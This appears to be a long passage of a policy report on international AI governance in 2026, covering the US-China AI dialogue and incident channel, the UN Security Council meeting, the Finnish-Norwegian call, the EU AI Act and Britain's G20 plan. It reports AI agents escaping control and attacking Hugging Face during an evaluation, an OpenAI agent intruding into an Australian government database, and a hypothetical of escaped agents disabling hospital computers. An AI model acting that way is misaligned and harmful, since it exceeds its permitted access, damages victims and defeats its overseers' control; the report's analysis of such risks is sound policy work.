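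The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a precedent for combining the two. The United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts in 1967. Countries without nuclear weapons then won changes, including a firmer promise on disarmament and regular reviews, before the treaty opened for signature in 1968. The United States and China could similarly agree on initial limits and start applying them to themselves while other governments negotiated benefits, voting rights and later amendments. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, published by the Canadian think tank CIGI, would address shared benefits, global risks and legitimate decision-making together.

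This approach risks letting the first members keep their privileges permanently. The nuclear treaty still recognises only the five powers that had tested a bomb before 1967 as nuclear-weapon states, and India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. An AI agreement could set a date on which the founders lose their special votes unless the wider membership renews them. The founders would resist such a clause, but other countries will have the most leverage to demand it before they agree to enforce the rules.

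## What the United States and China have agreed and refused

The United States and China would both have to agree to any effective limit on frontier AI. Their leaders discussed AI at three summits in 2026. By early December the two countries had agreed to hold a regular dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents, but neither had accepted a limit on how quickly its companies develop AI or how capable their models become.

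### What each government wants

President Trump wants to keep the American lead and rejects global rules. His administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". On 24 September 2026, the day he hosted Xi Jinping at the White House, Trump said he wanted to leave super intelligence (SI), his administration's name for AI in general, "exactly where it is". Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) also quotes him saying that China took the same position.

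After the summit, his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, adds that Kratsios rejected any "globalist scheme of control". These statements rule out a world authority for AI but not arrangements between two governments.

Xi wants AI to remain under human control. He told Trump in November that their countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against safety risks, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). China's Global AI Governance Initiative had already called for human control in October 2023. It also condemned using technological monopolies and unilateral measures to disrupt AI supply chains, an obvious reference to American chip controls.

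Chinese officials, unlike Trump, want worldwide rules. Foreign Minister Wang Yi proposed that the two countries discuss "globally applicable rules and standards" (Xinhua, *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts*, 2026). When asked in September whether talks with Washington would be enough, a ministry spokesman said the UN should be the main channel for governing AI (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026).

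Trump was therefore wrong if he meant that China also opposed global rules. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that Xi urged safeguards at the White House while Trump resisted curbs. But Trump had a point about concrete limits, because Chinese officials never offered in these statements to hold back a Chinese model, name a threshold or admit foreign inspectors. "Human control" could mean anything from an off switch to a ban on AI that does its own research, so Beijing can support it without yet giving anything up.

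Each government also suspected that warnings about AI served the other's interests. According to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), Trump called fears of extinction a "sick conspiracy" meant to help China, while Chinese leaders dismissed Dario Amodei's warnings as fearmongering meant to help the United States. The tone had softened by the end of September.

### From Geneva to Beijing

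The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The talks produced no joint statement, joint project or new rules, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

The Lima understanding was only a sentence in each side's account of the meeting, with no way to verify compliance. It covered only the final decision to launch, so either country could still use AI to detect missiles or advise commanders. If an officer launched because of a false AI warning, the decision would still count as under human control. Tsinghua CISS considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic and recommends looking for red lines that both sides can accept.

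Official talks resumed under Trump. After he visited Beijing for a summit in May 2026, China announced that the two governments would hold a dialogue on AI. According to Semafor, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it would cover ways to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) supported putting AI on the summit's agenda because American models had found security flaws that experts had missed for decades, and Chinese models would probably soon be able to do the same.

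In July, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) advised both governments to limit their dialogue to exchanging technical practices on hacking, weapons-related misuse and unreliable AI, and not to negotiate over export controls or access to American models. It also urged each side to send technical experts along with senior officials, partly because of how the Geneva meeting had stalled.

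### The September texts

On 20 September Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to be national security events. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent described this as a channel for communication, not a treaty. The American trade representative said that controls on chips and chip-making equipment were not part of the talks. China did not immediately accept the proposal.

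It had accepted a channel by the end of Xi's visit, which ran from 23 to 25 September. The American text is in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and the Chinese text is item seven of eight in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The two passages have nearly the same wording, with a few differences:

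| Subject | White House text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the dialogue exists | "established the U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "agree on the establishment of the China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| What it is for | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| When it meets | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
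| The channel | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

The American and Chinese texts differ most visibly in terminology. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026), but none of the eight Chinese items mentions this. The difference matters little in practice while the Trump administration uses the term for all AI. But superintelligence in the usual sense does not exist yet, so a later administration that read the American text literally could conclude that the channel covered nothing.

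The White House's word "established" suggests that the dialogue already existed, while the Chinese wording suggests that the governments still had to create it. Both texts refer to a "next" exchange, so the two sides apparently counted an earlier conversation as the first. The White House's phrase "by November" would have allowed a meeting in October.

The similarities matter more. Both governments promised only to "exchange views", which obliges neither to change anything. They also agreed to set up the channel, but neither claimed that it was working.

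### How the incident channel might work

Either government could use an incident channel to warn the other that an AI system from its own territory had escaped control and was attacking foreign networks. A government under attack could also use the channel to ask whether the other had ordered the attack. Tsinghua CISS warns that each side could easily mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for deliberate escalation.

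Suppose an American company's AI agents escaped its control and began shutting down hospital computers in Shanghai. A useful warning to Chinese officials would include the agents' network addresses, the model they ran on, how to block them and whether the company could still switch them off. The Chinese government would have to decide whether to believe that the incident was an accident, because a country that had attacked on purpose could claim the same. Help in stopping the agents would be more convincing than an assurance.

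Neither government has published rules for such a case. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, says it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough or what each side would tell the other. Some people compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", which was a pair of teleprinter links. The comparison is more useful if it also includes the 1971 agreement between Washington and Moscow on nuclear accidents.

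| | AI incident channel | Nuclear agreements of 1963 and 1971 |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | "SI incidents" or "AI incidents", undefined | Emergencies in general (1963); unexplained incidents and accidents that might detonate a nuclear weapon (1971) |
| Who must report | Unspecified | The two governments, which owned the weapons |
| Threshold | "National security events" in the US proposal; no agreed definition | A possible detonation that could create a risk of nuclear war (1971) |
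| Deadline | Unspecified | Immediately (1971) |
| Follow-up | Unspecified | The weapon's owner tries to make it harmless (1971) |
| Equipment | Unspecified | Terminals in both capitals, a cable and a backup radio link (1963) |

The 1963 hotline agreement did not define an emergency either, so a channel can be useful even when the definition is vague. But the agreement specified the equipment and required each government to deliver messages promptly to its leader. The line opened ten weeks after the signing, and leaders first used it in a crisis during the Arab-Israeli war of 1967. The duty to report accidents came eight years after the hotline, which lends some support to starting with a simple line and adding rules later.

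Private companies run most frontier AI, unlike nuclear weapons, which belonged to governments. Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* adds that arms control mainly dealt with threats between states, while AI also brings threats from private groups and from the systems themselves. Washington can warn Beijing only about incidents it knows of, so the channel depends on what companies must report to their own governments.

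California requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The attack by AI agents on Hugging Face in July lasted only a few days, so a company could meet the 15-day deadline and still report such an attack after it had ended. Chinese rules give many network operators between one and four hours to report serious cybersecurity incidents, but they don't cover AI misbehavior that causes no such incident. The two governments would need a common deadline for companies that is much shorter than California's 15 days.

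If the two countries must report an incident only after it causes deaths or heavy damage, the report may come too late to help. The Hugging Face attack might not have qualified because it did little economic damage, although another government would want to know about such behaviour. If they must report every escape from a test environment, each side would reveal a lot about its own models and might stop reporting. A reasonable compromise would be to report any AI system that its operator cannot stop and that has reached, or could soon reach, computers in the other country.

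The AI channel would also need someone to answer it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart even though the two ministries had a direct line. Bessent and He, who discussed the AI channel, are economic officials, and neither has publicly named an office that would staff it at night. The September outcomes also included a promise to conclude a memorandum on military crisis communication, which might cover accidents involving AI weapons.

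### What happened in November

On 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). An exchange on testing would be a useful addition, because the September texts did not mention it. He said the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, but that the two countries should "harbor no illusions" about their differences.

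Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen for about an hour on 19 November and discussed AI. It is unclear whether the dialogue promised for that month also took place. Neither Xinhua's account of the meeting nor AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), which reports Bessent's remarks from the next day, mentions a session of the dialogue or any result on testing or the incident channel. Officials may count the leaders' conversation as the dialogue, or specialists may have met without publicity.

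#### The reported "minimum guardrails"

BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) cites an NBC interview with Trump as the source for its headline. According to the article, Trump said he thought it was good to have at least minimum guardrails, but that the leaders had not discussed what "minimum" meant. The article gives sums in yen and appears to be a translation, so his exact words are uncertain. News Made Clear's *Trump says he and Xi want to work together on AI safety* (2026) reports only a wish to cooperate on safety rules.

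Xinhua's account contains no such agreement. Xi called for coordination and human control, which is compatible with guardrails but does not commit him to any. BigGo Finance also reports that Trump said the same day he would not allow strong regulation meant to control or suppress SI. The phrase is therefore best read as Trump's description of a conversation, not the name of an agreement.

#### Humans in military decisions

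The evidence for an understanding on military AI is better. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". If both governments accept this, it extends the Lima understanding well beyond nuclear weapons.

Xinhua mentions human control of AI in general but not this military rule, so the details come only from Bessent. He described it both as a rule for "any military decisions", which would cover a drone choosing a target, and as a rule for major operations, which might not. He also did not explain what "involved" means. An officer who had to approve 600 targets an hour proposed by software would be involved, but would have only six seconds for each and could hardly exercise much judgement.

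Even a precise rule on military decisions would not slow frontier development, because companies could train more capable models and automate their research without breaking the rule.

### Chip controls and accusations of copying

The United States refuses to limit its own companies but tries to slow China's by restricting their access to computing power. Bessent said in November that the most advanced chip China could buy under licence was still Nvidia's H200, which he called second-tier.

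Chinese developers had found a legal way around the controls by renting better chips in other countries. The Commerce Department issued a rule to close this gap on 16 November, and it took effect three days later, the day the leaders met in Shenzhen. The rule requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

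The US restrictions could have a large effect. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses access entirely. Beijing could reasonably see the restrictions as a slowdown that applies only to China. American officials can reply that a state doesn't need a treaty to decide what it sells, and that the chips would also help China's army.

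Experts disagree about whether the AI talks should include chip export controls. Domino Theory's *How chip export controls might factor into the U.S.-China AI safety dialogue* reports that Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks Washington should consider loosening the controls in return for a safety pact. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA Group worries that American hostility to Chinese AI will make technical talks harder. MacCarthy and Schonander want to keep chips out of the talks because a dispute over them could wreck a modest exchange.

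Leaving chips out makes sense for an incident channel, since both countries benefit from warnings even if they get nothing else in return. It makes less sense for a limit on development, because chips are what Beijing most wants to discuss and excluding them removes Washington's best offer. The main objection to Mallaby's trade is that the United States could not take the chips back if China broke the pact. The United States could reduce that risk by licensing the chips in small batches and having inspectors confirm compliance before each one.

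The controls may also make a later agreement harder to check. Bessent says China has ordered few H200s because it is building its own supply of chips, although he thinks it is many years behind. If Chinese factories replace imports, inspectors will also need access to those factories to keep a chip registry complete.

Accusations of copying add to the distrust. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that three American security agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and three other companies of "industrial scale" distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The agencies published the accusation on 8 September, about two weeks before Xi's visit.

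Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models. Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique in July talks, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). In the same report, an unnamed American official calls distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones, while two people familiar with Chinese developers call it one factor among several.

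This dispute complicates the technical exchange that Bessent wants. Officials can discuss how to test for dangerous abilities without much commercial risk, but a company that explained how it detects suspicious users would also help distillers avoid detection. But if the American official is right about distillation, the United States has less to fear from a slowdown, because Chinese companies that depend on American models would slow down too.

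### An opening or a substitute

On an optimistic reading, the two governments are building the habits and offices that a stronger agreement would need. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, sees an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized", according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The range of subjects has also widened, from nuclear launch decisions in 2024 to AI incidents, model testing and military decisions in 2026. The newsletter AI Safety in China finds that Chinese policy experts appear open to discussing the risks of advanced AI.

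Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* expects the US-China process to take at least one to two years, because each country needs institutions that can test models, agree on risk thresholds and speak with authority. The process could then lead to technical channels between expert bodies and narrow measures on hacking and biological misuse, and perhaps later to measures on recursive self-improvement.

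Sceptics can read the same events as a way to avoid limits. By announcing a dialogue at a summit, both leaders can show concern while their countries' companies carry on as before. Kratsios said that talks must not lead to global governance, and China can praise human control without restricting any model. Two years is also a long time at the current pace of AI progress.

Neither government has moved towards limits, so on that question the record so far fits the sceptical reading better. But the dialogue probably didn't take the place of a treaty, because in September Trump was not prepared to accept any guardrails. Without it, the two governments would likely have had no contact on AI. The channel would be worth having even if it never led further, provided that someone defines what counts as an incident and answers the messages.

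Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. They could show that the channel is more than an announcement by naming the responsible offices, setting a deadline for warnings and ordering a joint exercise based on an invented incident. These steps would not require a treaty or changes to the chip controls. A limit on development would require much more. The trade truce between the two countries expires on 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*), so they have other urgent things to negotiate first.

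## Responses at the United Nations, in Europe and elsewhere

Most governments have no frontier developer to restrain and take no part in the talks between the United States and China. In the autumn of 2026 they pressed for controls through the United Nations, through joint declarations by willing countries, and through plans for the G20, whose members are 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union.

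### The Security Council meeting of 23 September 2026

France used its rotating presidency of the Council in September to convene a meeting on AI and international security, chaired by its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot. It was the first Council meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including loss of control. Britain had held the Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023 and the United States the second in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). Members also held an informal dialogue three weeks before the French meeting, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* (2026).

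The Security Council deals with threats to international peace and security, so France had to explain why AI safety belonged there. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), France argued that AI gives more people access to expertise in hacking, biology and chemistry that can serve peaceful or harmful ends. Recent events helped its case. That week the UN's scientific panel published a brief on the Hugging Face attack, and on the day of the meeting Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

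#### What the four briefers asked for

Yoshua Bengio named three threats: catastrophic misuse, loss of control and the concentration of power. He asked for licences for frontier developers, a common definition of an AI incident, a shared way to report incidents, and international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design. Stanciuc reports that Bengio acknowledged many people suspect the companies' warnings are a marketing stunt, but said independent experts had confirmed how the agents behaved.

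Sam Altman of OpenAI said companies should not build a system unless they have strong evidence that they can align it, monitor it and keep it safe. Applied strictly, this would be a conditional pause on any system without such evidence. Xinhua's detailed account of the speeches includes no proposal from him about who would judge the evidence. He also told the Council that laboratories in San Francisco could not make the most important decisions alone, according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026).

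Dario Amodei's requests included the ban on AI-made biological weapons and a system for notifying other countries of incidents that matter to global security. He also wanted states to be able to verify that others were keeping their commitments, but neither American nor Chinese officials have offered to allow such verification.

Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, disagreed with part of this even though OpenAI's agents had attacked his company. He sees the biggest danger as "asymmetry", in which attackers may have stronger AI than defenders, and a few companies or countries may have far more of it than everyone else. He wanted more open-source AI and warned that science-fiction imagery should not drive decisions. He also suggested making companies share full traces, the records of what their agents did. That would have helped other targets of the July attack, but hackers can also learn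 new methods from raw traces, so companies would probably have to share some of them privately.

In Xinhua's account, none of the four asked the Council to order a pause.

#### How the members answered

Speaking for the United States, Michael Kratsios said worries about control were "not a reason to pause" AI development or to create new global structures for it. Borenstein and Peltz also quote him offering allies and partners a share in the technology's benefits. Access to American models is valuable to a country with no frontier developer, so the offer gives such a country a reason not to press Washington too hard.

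Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said of the company heads' warnings, "We cannot ignore them because they are right." He wanted a single set of global standards. Barrot compared AI to atomic energy and went further than Miliband. According to *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, a Chinese-language news agency report (尚 and 谭, 2026), he said that AI capabilities must develop in step with people's ability to understand, assess and control the risks. Taken literally, that is an argument for a slowdown whenever safety work falls behind. He also urged countries to write common rules within the UN and set up a global mechanism to govern AI.

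China's ambassador, Fu Cong, supported a global framework but spent much of his speech on access to technology. According to Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026), he criticised exclusive "small circles" and said countries had the right to choose their own AI products. He called for a crackdown on misuse of AI by terrorists and criminals, and said humans must keep the final say over military AI. Fu wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, but he also invited more countries to join the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China founded outside the UN.

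Russia's deputy ambassador, Alexander Lepkin, agreed that people must control AI but said each state should decide its own controls. He wanted any international dialogue to be between governments and to work by consensus. That would let any one country block an agreement and give company heads no formal say.

Ambassador Lewis Garseedah Brown II of Liberia, one of the Security Council's ten elected members, argued that any technology affecting war, sovereignty and geopolitical stability is "squarely within the purview of the Council", according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). He said the Council should not wait for a collapse before organising collective defences, but warned against regulating too much or too little.

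#### What a veto means here

The meeting was a briefing, and neither Borenstein and Peltz nor Xinhua mentions a resolution or joint statement. That is unsurprising, because any permanent member can veto a resolution, and a statement by the Council's president needs the agreement of all 15 members. The decision to hold a meeting is procedural, so no member can veto it. The United States could therefore listen to the company heads without risking an outcome it disliked.

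A permanent member can also abstain and let a text pass. A narrow resolution, such as one against helping terrorists use AI for biological weapons, would be more likely to pass this way than a general framework. But Kratsios's statement suggests the United States would veto a text that created a new regulator, and Russia would probably oppose one too.

### The General Assembly and the Finnish-Norwegian call

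The Center on International Cooperation reports that 128 of 194 statements in the General Assembly's annual debate mentioned AI. Only five delegations had raised it four years earlier. In his farewell address, Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing" of AI, using the same word as Amodei and the AI company employees. President Emmanuel Macron of France and President Alexander Stubb of Finland pressed for stronger controls, while President Trump rejected any international scheme. Volodymyr Zelenskyy of Ukraine was more concerned with war and warned that AI might soon begin to decide what happens on the battlefield.

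The most specific proposal from governments that week was the declaration that Finland and Norway launched on 21 September, President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). It has three parts:

1. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment, and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
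2. Governments should coordinate standards, report serious incidents to one another and make sure that every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

The third part comes closest to the institutions that researchers have proposed. However, crossing a threshold would lead only to a meeting, and the signatories did not say what the threshold should be or whether the developer would have to stop in the meantime. The word "explore" also commits nobody to creating the institution.

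The declaration launched with 22 signatures from 20 countries and the European Commission. Finland's president and prime minister both signed. Aguirre gives the number of countries as 22, apparently by counting signatures. The signatories included Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, South Africa, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, along with Bahrain, Denmark and Latvia, three of the Security Council's elected members. None of the Council's five permanent members signed at the launch, so the coalition lacks the two countries where the leading developers are based.

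Such a coalition could avoid the veto by working through the General Assembly, where every state has one vote. The Assembly created the UN's scientific panel and appointed its members despite American opposition. But its resolutions on AI do not bind states, so the United States and China would be free to ignore any institution it set up.

### The Global Dialogue on AI Governance

The UN General Assembly's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, open to all 193 member states, began its first session in Geneva on 6 July 2026. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global governance system and warned against letting AI "vibe-code" humanity's future. Vibe-coding means having AI write software from a loose description, often without checking the result closely.

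The Dialogue has so far given governments a place to talk and to hear from the scientific panel. It has imposed no duties, and its mandate excludes military uses of AI. Its main value is that it includes the many countries that smaller forums leave out. Weeks before the Dialogue met, AI executives had joined the leaders of the G7, a group of rich democracies, at their summit in Évian, where most countries were not represented. The Dialogue's next session is due in New York in 2027.

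### The AI summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

Before the Dialogue existed, governments mainly discussed AI at a series of summits outside the UN. The hosts' choice of names shows how the subject changed:

| Summit | What governments signed | Who held back | Main emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley, November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration: 28 countries and the EU | No major AI power | Severe risks from frontier models |
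| AI Seoul Summit, May 2024 | Ministers' statement on safety, innovation and inclusion: 27 countries and the EU | China | Safety, alongside innovation and inclusion |
| AI Action Summit, Paris, February 2025 | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI: about 60 countries | The United States and Britain | Investment, jobs and public benefit |
| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi, February 2026 | New Delhi Declaration: nearly 90 countries and international organisations | No major AI power | Access to AI and economic growth |

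All four texts are voluntary. The Bletchley summit produced the broadest agreement on catastrophic risk, and the Seoul summit produced the most concrete promises. At Seoul, sixteen companies, including one from China, pledged to publish safety frameworks and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves.

In Paris the emphasis moved sharply towards growth. US Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety, and warned against excessive regulation. Neither the United States nor Britain signed the summit's declaration, but Britain gave almost the opposite reason, saying that the text offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal enough with national security.

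The New Delhi Declaration regained the support of the United States and the United Kingdom, largely because it required little of them. It dealt mostly with spreading AI's benefits, and Kratsios said at the summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. Leading companies separately promised to share data on how people use AI and to improve how they test their models in more languages. These promises would help countries such as India but do not limit the most capable models.

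The series suggests that governments can attract more signatures by asking for less. The emphasis can also change back quickly. Seven months after New Delhi, following the summer's attacks by AI agents, the Security Council was discussing loss of control.

### Europe's law and the Paris Call

The European Union has gone further than the summits by passing a binding law, the AI Act. The law presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. The European Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute, based on its capabilities or other criteria, so the law can still cover capable models if better training methods reduce the compute they need.

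A company that offers such a model in the EU must test it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce its systemic risks. It must also secure the model against theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025. A year later the Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

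A voluntary code of practice gives signatories two days to file a first incident report if a model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other serious harm. The infrastructure and cybersecurity deadlines are much shorter than California's general limit of 15 days, and would suit an international incident channel better.

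The AI Act applies to American and Chinese developers that want European customers, which makes it the closest thing to a cross-border rule on frontier AI now in force. But it excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, and a company in that position could argue that it had no duty to report the attack. The Act also covers recursive self-improvement less well than it covers models on sale, because a developer could use a powerful model privately to build its successor and offer only a weaker model in Europe.

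France tried to build on this by involving company heads as well as governments. On 9 November the leaders of France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed the Paris Call, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI. Google, Meta, Germany, Britain and the European Commission are not among those listed in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), which remains open to new signatories.

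The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, including misuse, growing autonomy and loss of control. They will publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format in a public repository, which could help with the mismatched results that the international testing network found. The companies also accepted oversight by national authorities and independent third-party evaluation, though the declaration is not legally binding.

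The Canadian text of the declaration lists transparency, incident reporting and risk management as areas where the participants agreed that quick results were needed. The French text, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), adds verification. Neither government has explained the difference. Verification matters because it lets outsiders check how a company manages risks instead of relying on its word.

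Four days later EU leaders held their first in-depth discussion of AI, in Dublin. Xinhua's report of the meeting focuses on competitiveness. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen described plans for seven "gigafactories", or large computing centres, costing about €30 billion, and said Europe needed at least €500 billion for its wider goal of technological sovereignty. She had signed the Finnish-Norwegian call less than two months earlier. That goal is compatible with the aim of the call. If Europe had its own frontier models, it would have more influence over any agreement, but also more to lose from a slowdown.

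### Britain's plan for the G20

Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the General Assembly in September that he would put AI at the centre of the presidency and work towards common global principles and standards, according to B.T.'s *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder* (2026). Stanciuc's *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (2026) describes him as presenting Britain as an honest broker.

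On 30 November Burnham gave the plan a name, the "Manchester Compact", and warned that AI systems able to build themselves without human control would be a dangerous tipping point. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails he wants countries to agree on:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents.
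- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.

The second and third are practical, and resemble what Amodei, the Finnish-Norwegian coalition and the Paris signatories have asked for. The first is much harder, because nobody can yet guarantee it for a highly autonomous system. A country that took it seriously would have to stop any model that failed to meet it, but Burnham has not said the compact would require this. The fourth is hard to reconcile with open-weight models.

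Britain can offer more technical help than most potential brokers. Burnham said its AI Security Institute would publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, and he is opening its expertise to other countries. The government will give its full list of priorities only after that summit, according to a ministerial answer of 27 November in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

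The G20 includes the United States, China, Russia and India, so an agreement there would cover nearly all frontier development. The G20 cannot make law, though, and normally works by consensus. In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, published by the London think tank Chatham House, Krasodomski (2026) argues that Britain needs the support of both Washington and Beijing. The other members could go ahead without one of them, as they did in 2025, when they adopted a declaration at the Johannesburg summit despite a US boycott. But a compact on frontier AI without the United States, which has the strongest models, would mainly commit countries that do little frontier development.

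British officials can therefore choose between a broad text that Trump might accept and a stricter one for a smaller group. Incident reporting looks like a more promising place to start than "human control", because the United States has already agreed with China on a channel for incidents, and every government can benefit from a warning.

### Access and a voice for other countries

Besides the danger of an AI catastrophe, many developing countries worry that a few countries and companies will control the technology, set the rules and keep most of the gains. *Governing AI for Humanity*, a 2024 report by a UN advisory body, found that 118 countries, mostly in the developing world, took part in none of seven prominent international AI initiatives, while seven countries took part in all of them.

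Rules written by a few parties may suit everyone else badly. A requirement for expensive tests before release could keep a small African developer out of the market, and restrictions on open-weight models would remove the cheapest way to run a capable model locally. Delangue's warning about asymmetry is closer to these concerns than the other briefers' proposals are.

China appeals to the same concerns. Fu told the Council that AI must not become a game for rich countries, and asked for developing countries to have more representation. At another Council debate on 24 November, he again called for unity and said new technologies could help keep the peace or escalate conflicts, according to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026). The United States also offers access, but as a benefit for allies and partners, who get no share in making the rules.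 A poorer country could accept help from both, though technology that comes with one supplier's standards may be costly to replace.

Kenya and South Africa signed the Finnish-Norwegian call, which links stronger oversight to wider access. This suggests at least some African governments do not see safety rules merely as a way to hold them back. The bargain will depend on money, because a country can make little use of a right to "trusted evaluation" if it lacks trained testers or computers. The signatories did not promise any funding.

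Countries without frontier developers also have a direct interest in incident reports. Australia is a rich country with its own testing institute, but it learned of the OpenAI agent's intrusion only months afterwards, according to The News International. A poorer country might never find out. A duty to warn the victim would burden frontier developers less than most of what these governments have asked for.

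### Where the main governments stand

The table is based on governments' own declarations and their officials' speeches up to early December 2026. "No stated position" means that the declarations and speeches described so far take no side on the proposal. The column for the September call covers what its signatories, including the European Commission, Kenya and South Africa, endorsed together.

| Proposal | United States | China | Russia | Britain | France | Signatories of the September call |
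|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow or pause frontier development | Opposes: Borenstein and Peltz | No stated position | No stated position | No stated position | Supports keeping pace with safety: 尚 and 谭 | No stated position |
| Ban superintelligence | Opposes any international scheme: Aguirre | No stated position | No stated position | No stated position | No stated position | No stated position |
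| Ban the use of AI to make biological weapons | No stated position on a new ban | No stated position on a new ban | No stated position | No stated position | No stated position | No stated position |
| Common testing standards | Supports joint work on methods: NIST | Supports aligning standards: Xinhua | No stated position | Supports: Prime Minister's Office | Supports: Élysée | Support: President of the Republic of Finland |
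| Report serious incidents to other countries | Supports a channel with China: White House | Supports a channel with the United States: Xinhua | No stated position | Supports quick reporting by developers: Prime Minister's Office | Supports: Élysée | Support: President of the Republic of Finland |
| Create a global institution or mechanism | Opposes: Borenstein and Peltz | Supports a UN-led framework: Xinhua | Opposes controls set above national level: 尚 and 谭 | No stated position | Supports one within the UN: 尚 and 谭 | Support exploring one: President of the Republic of Finland |
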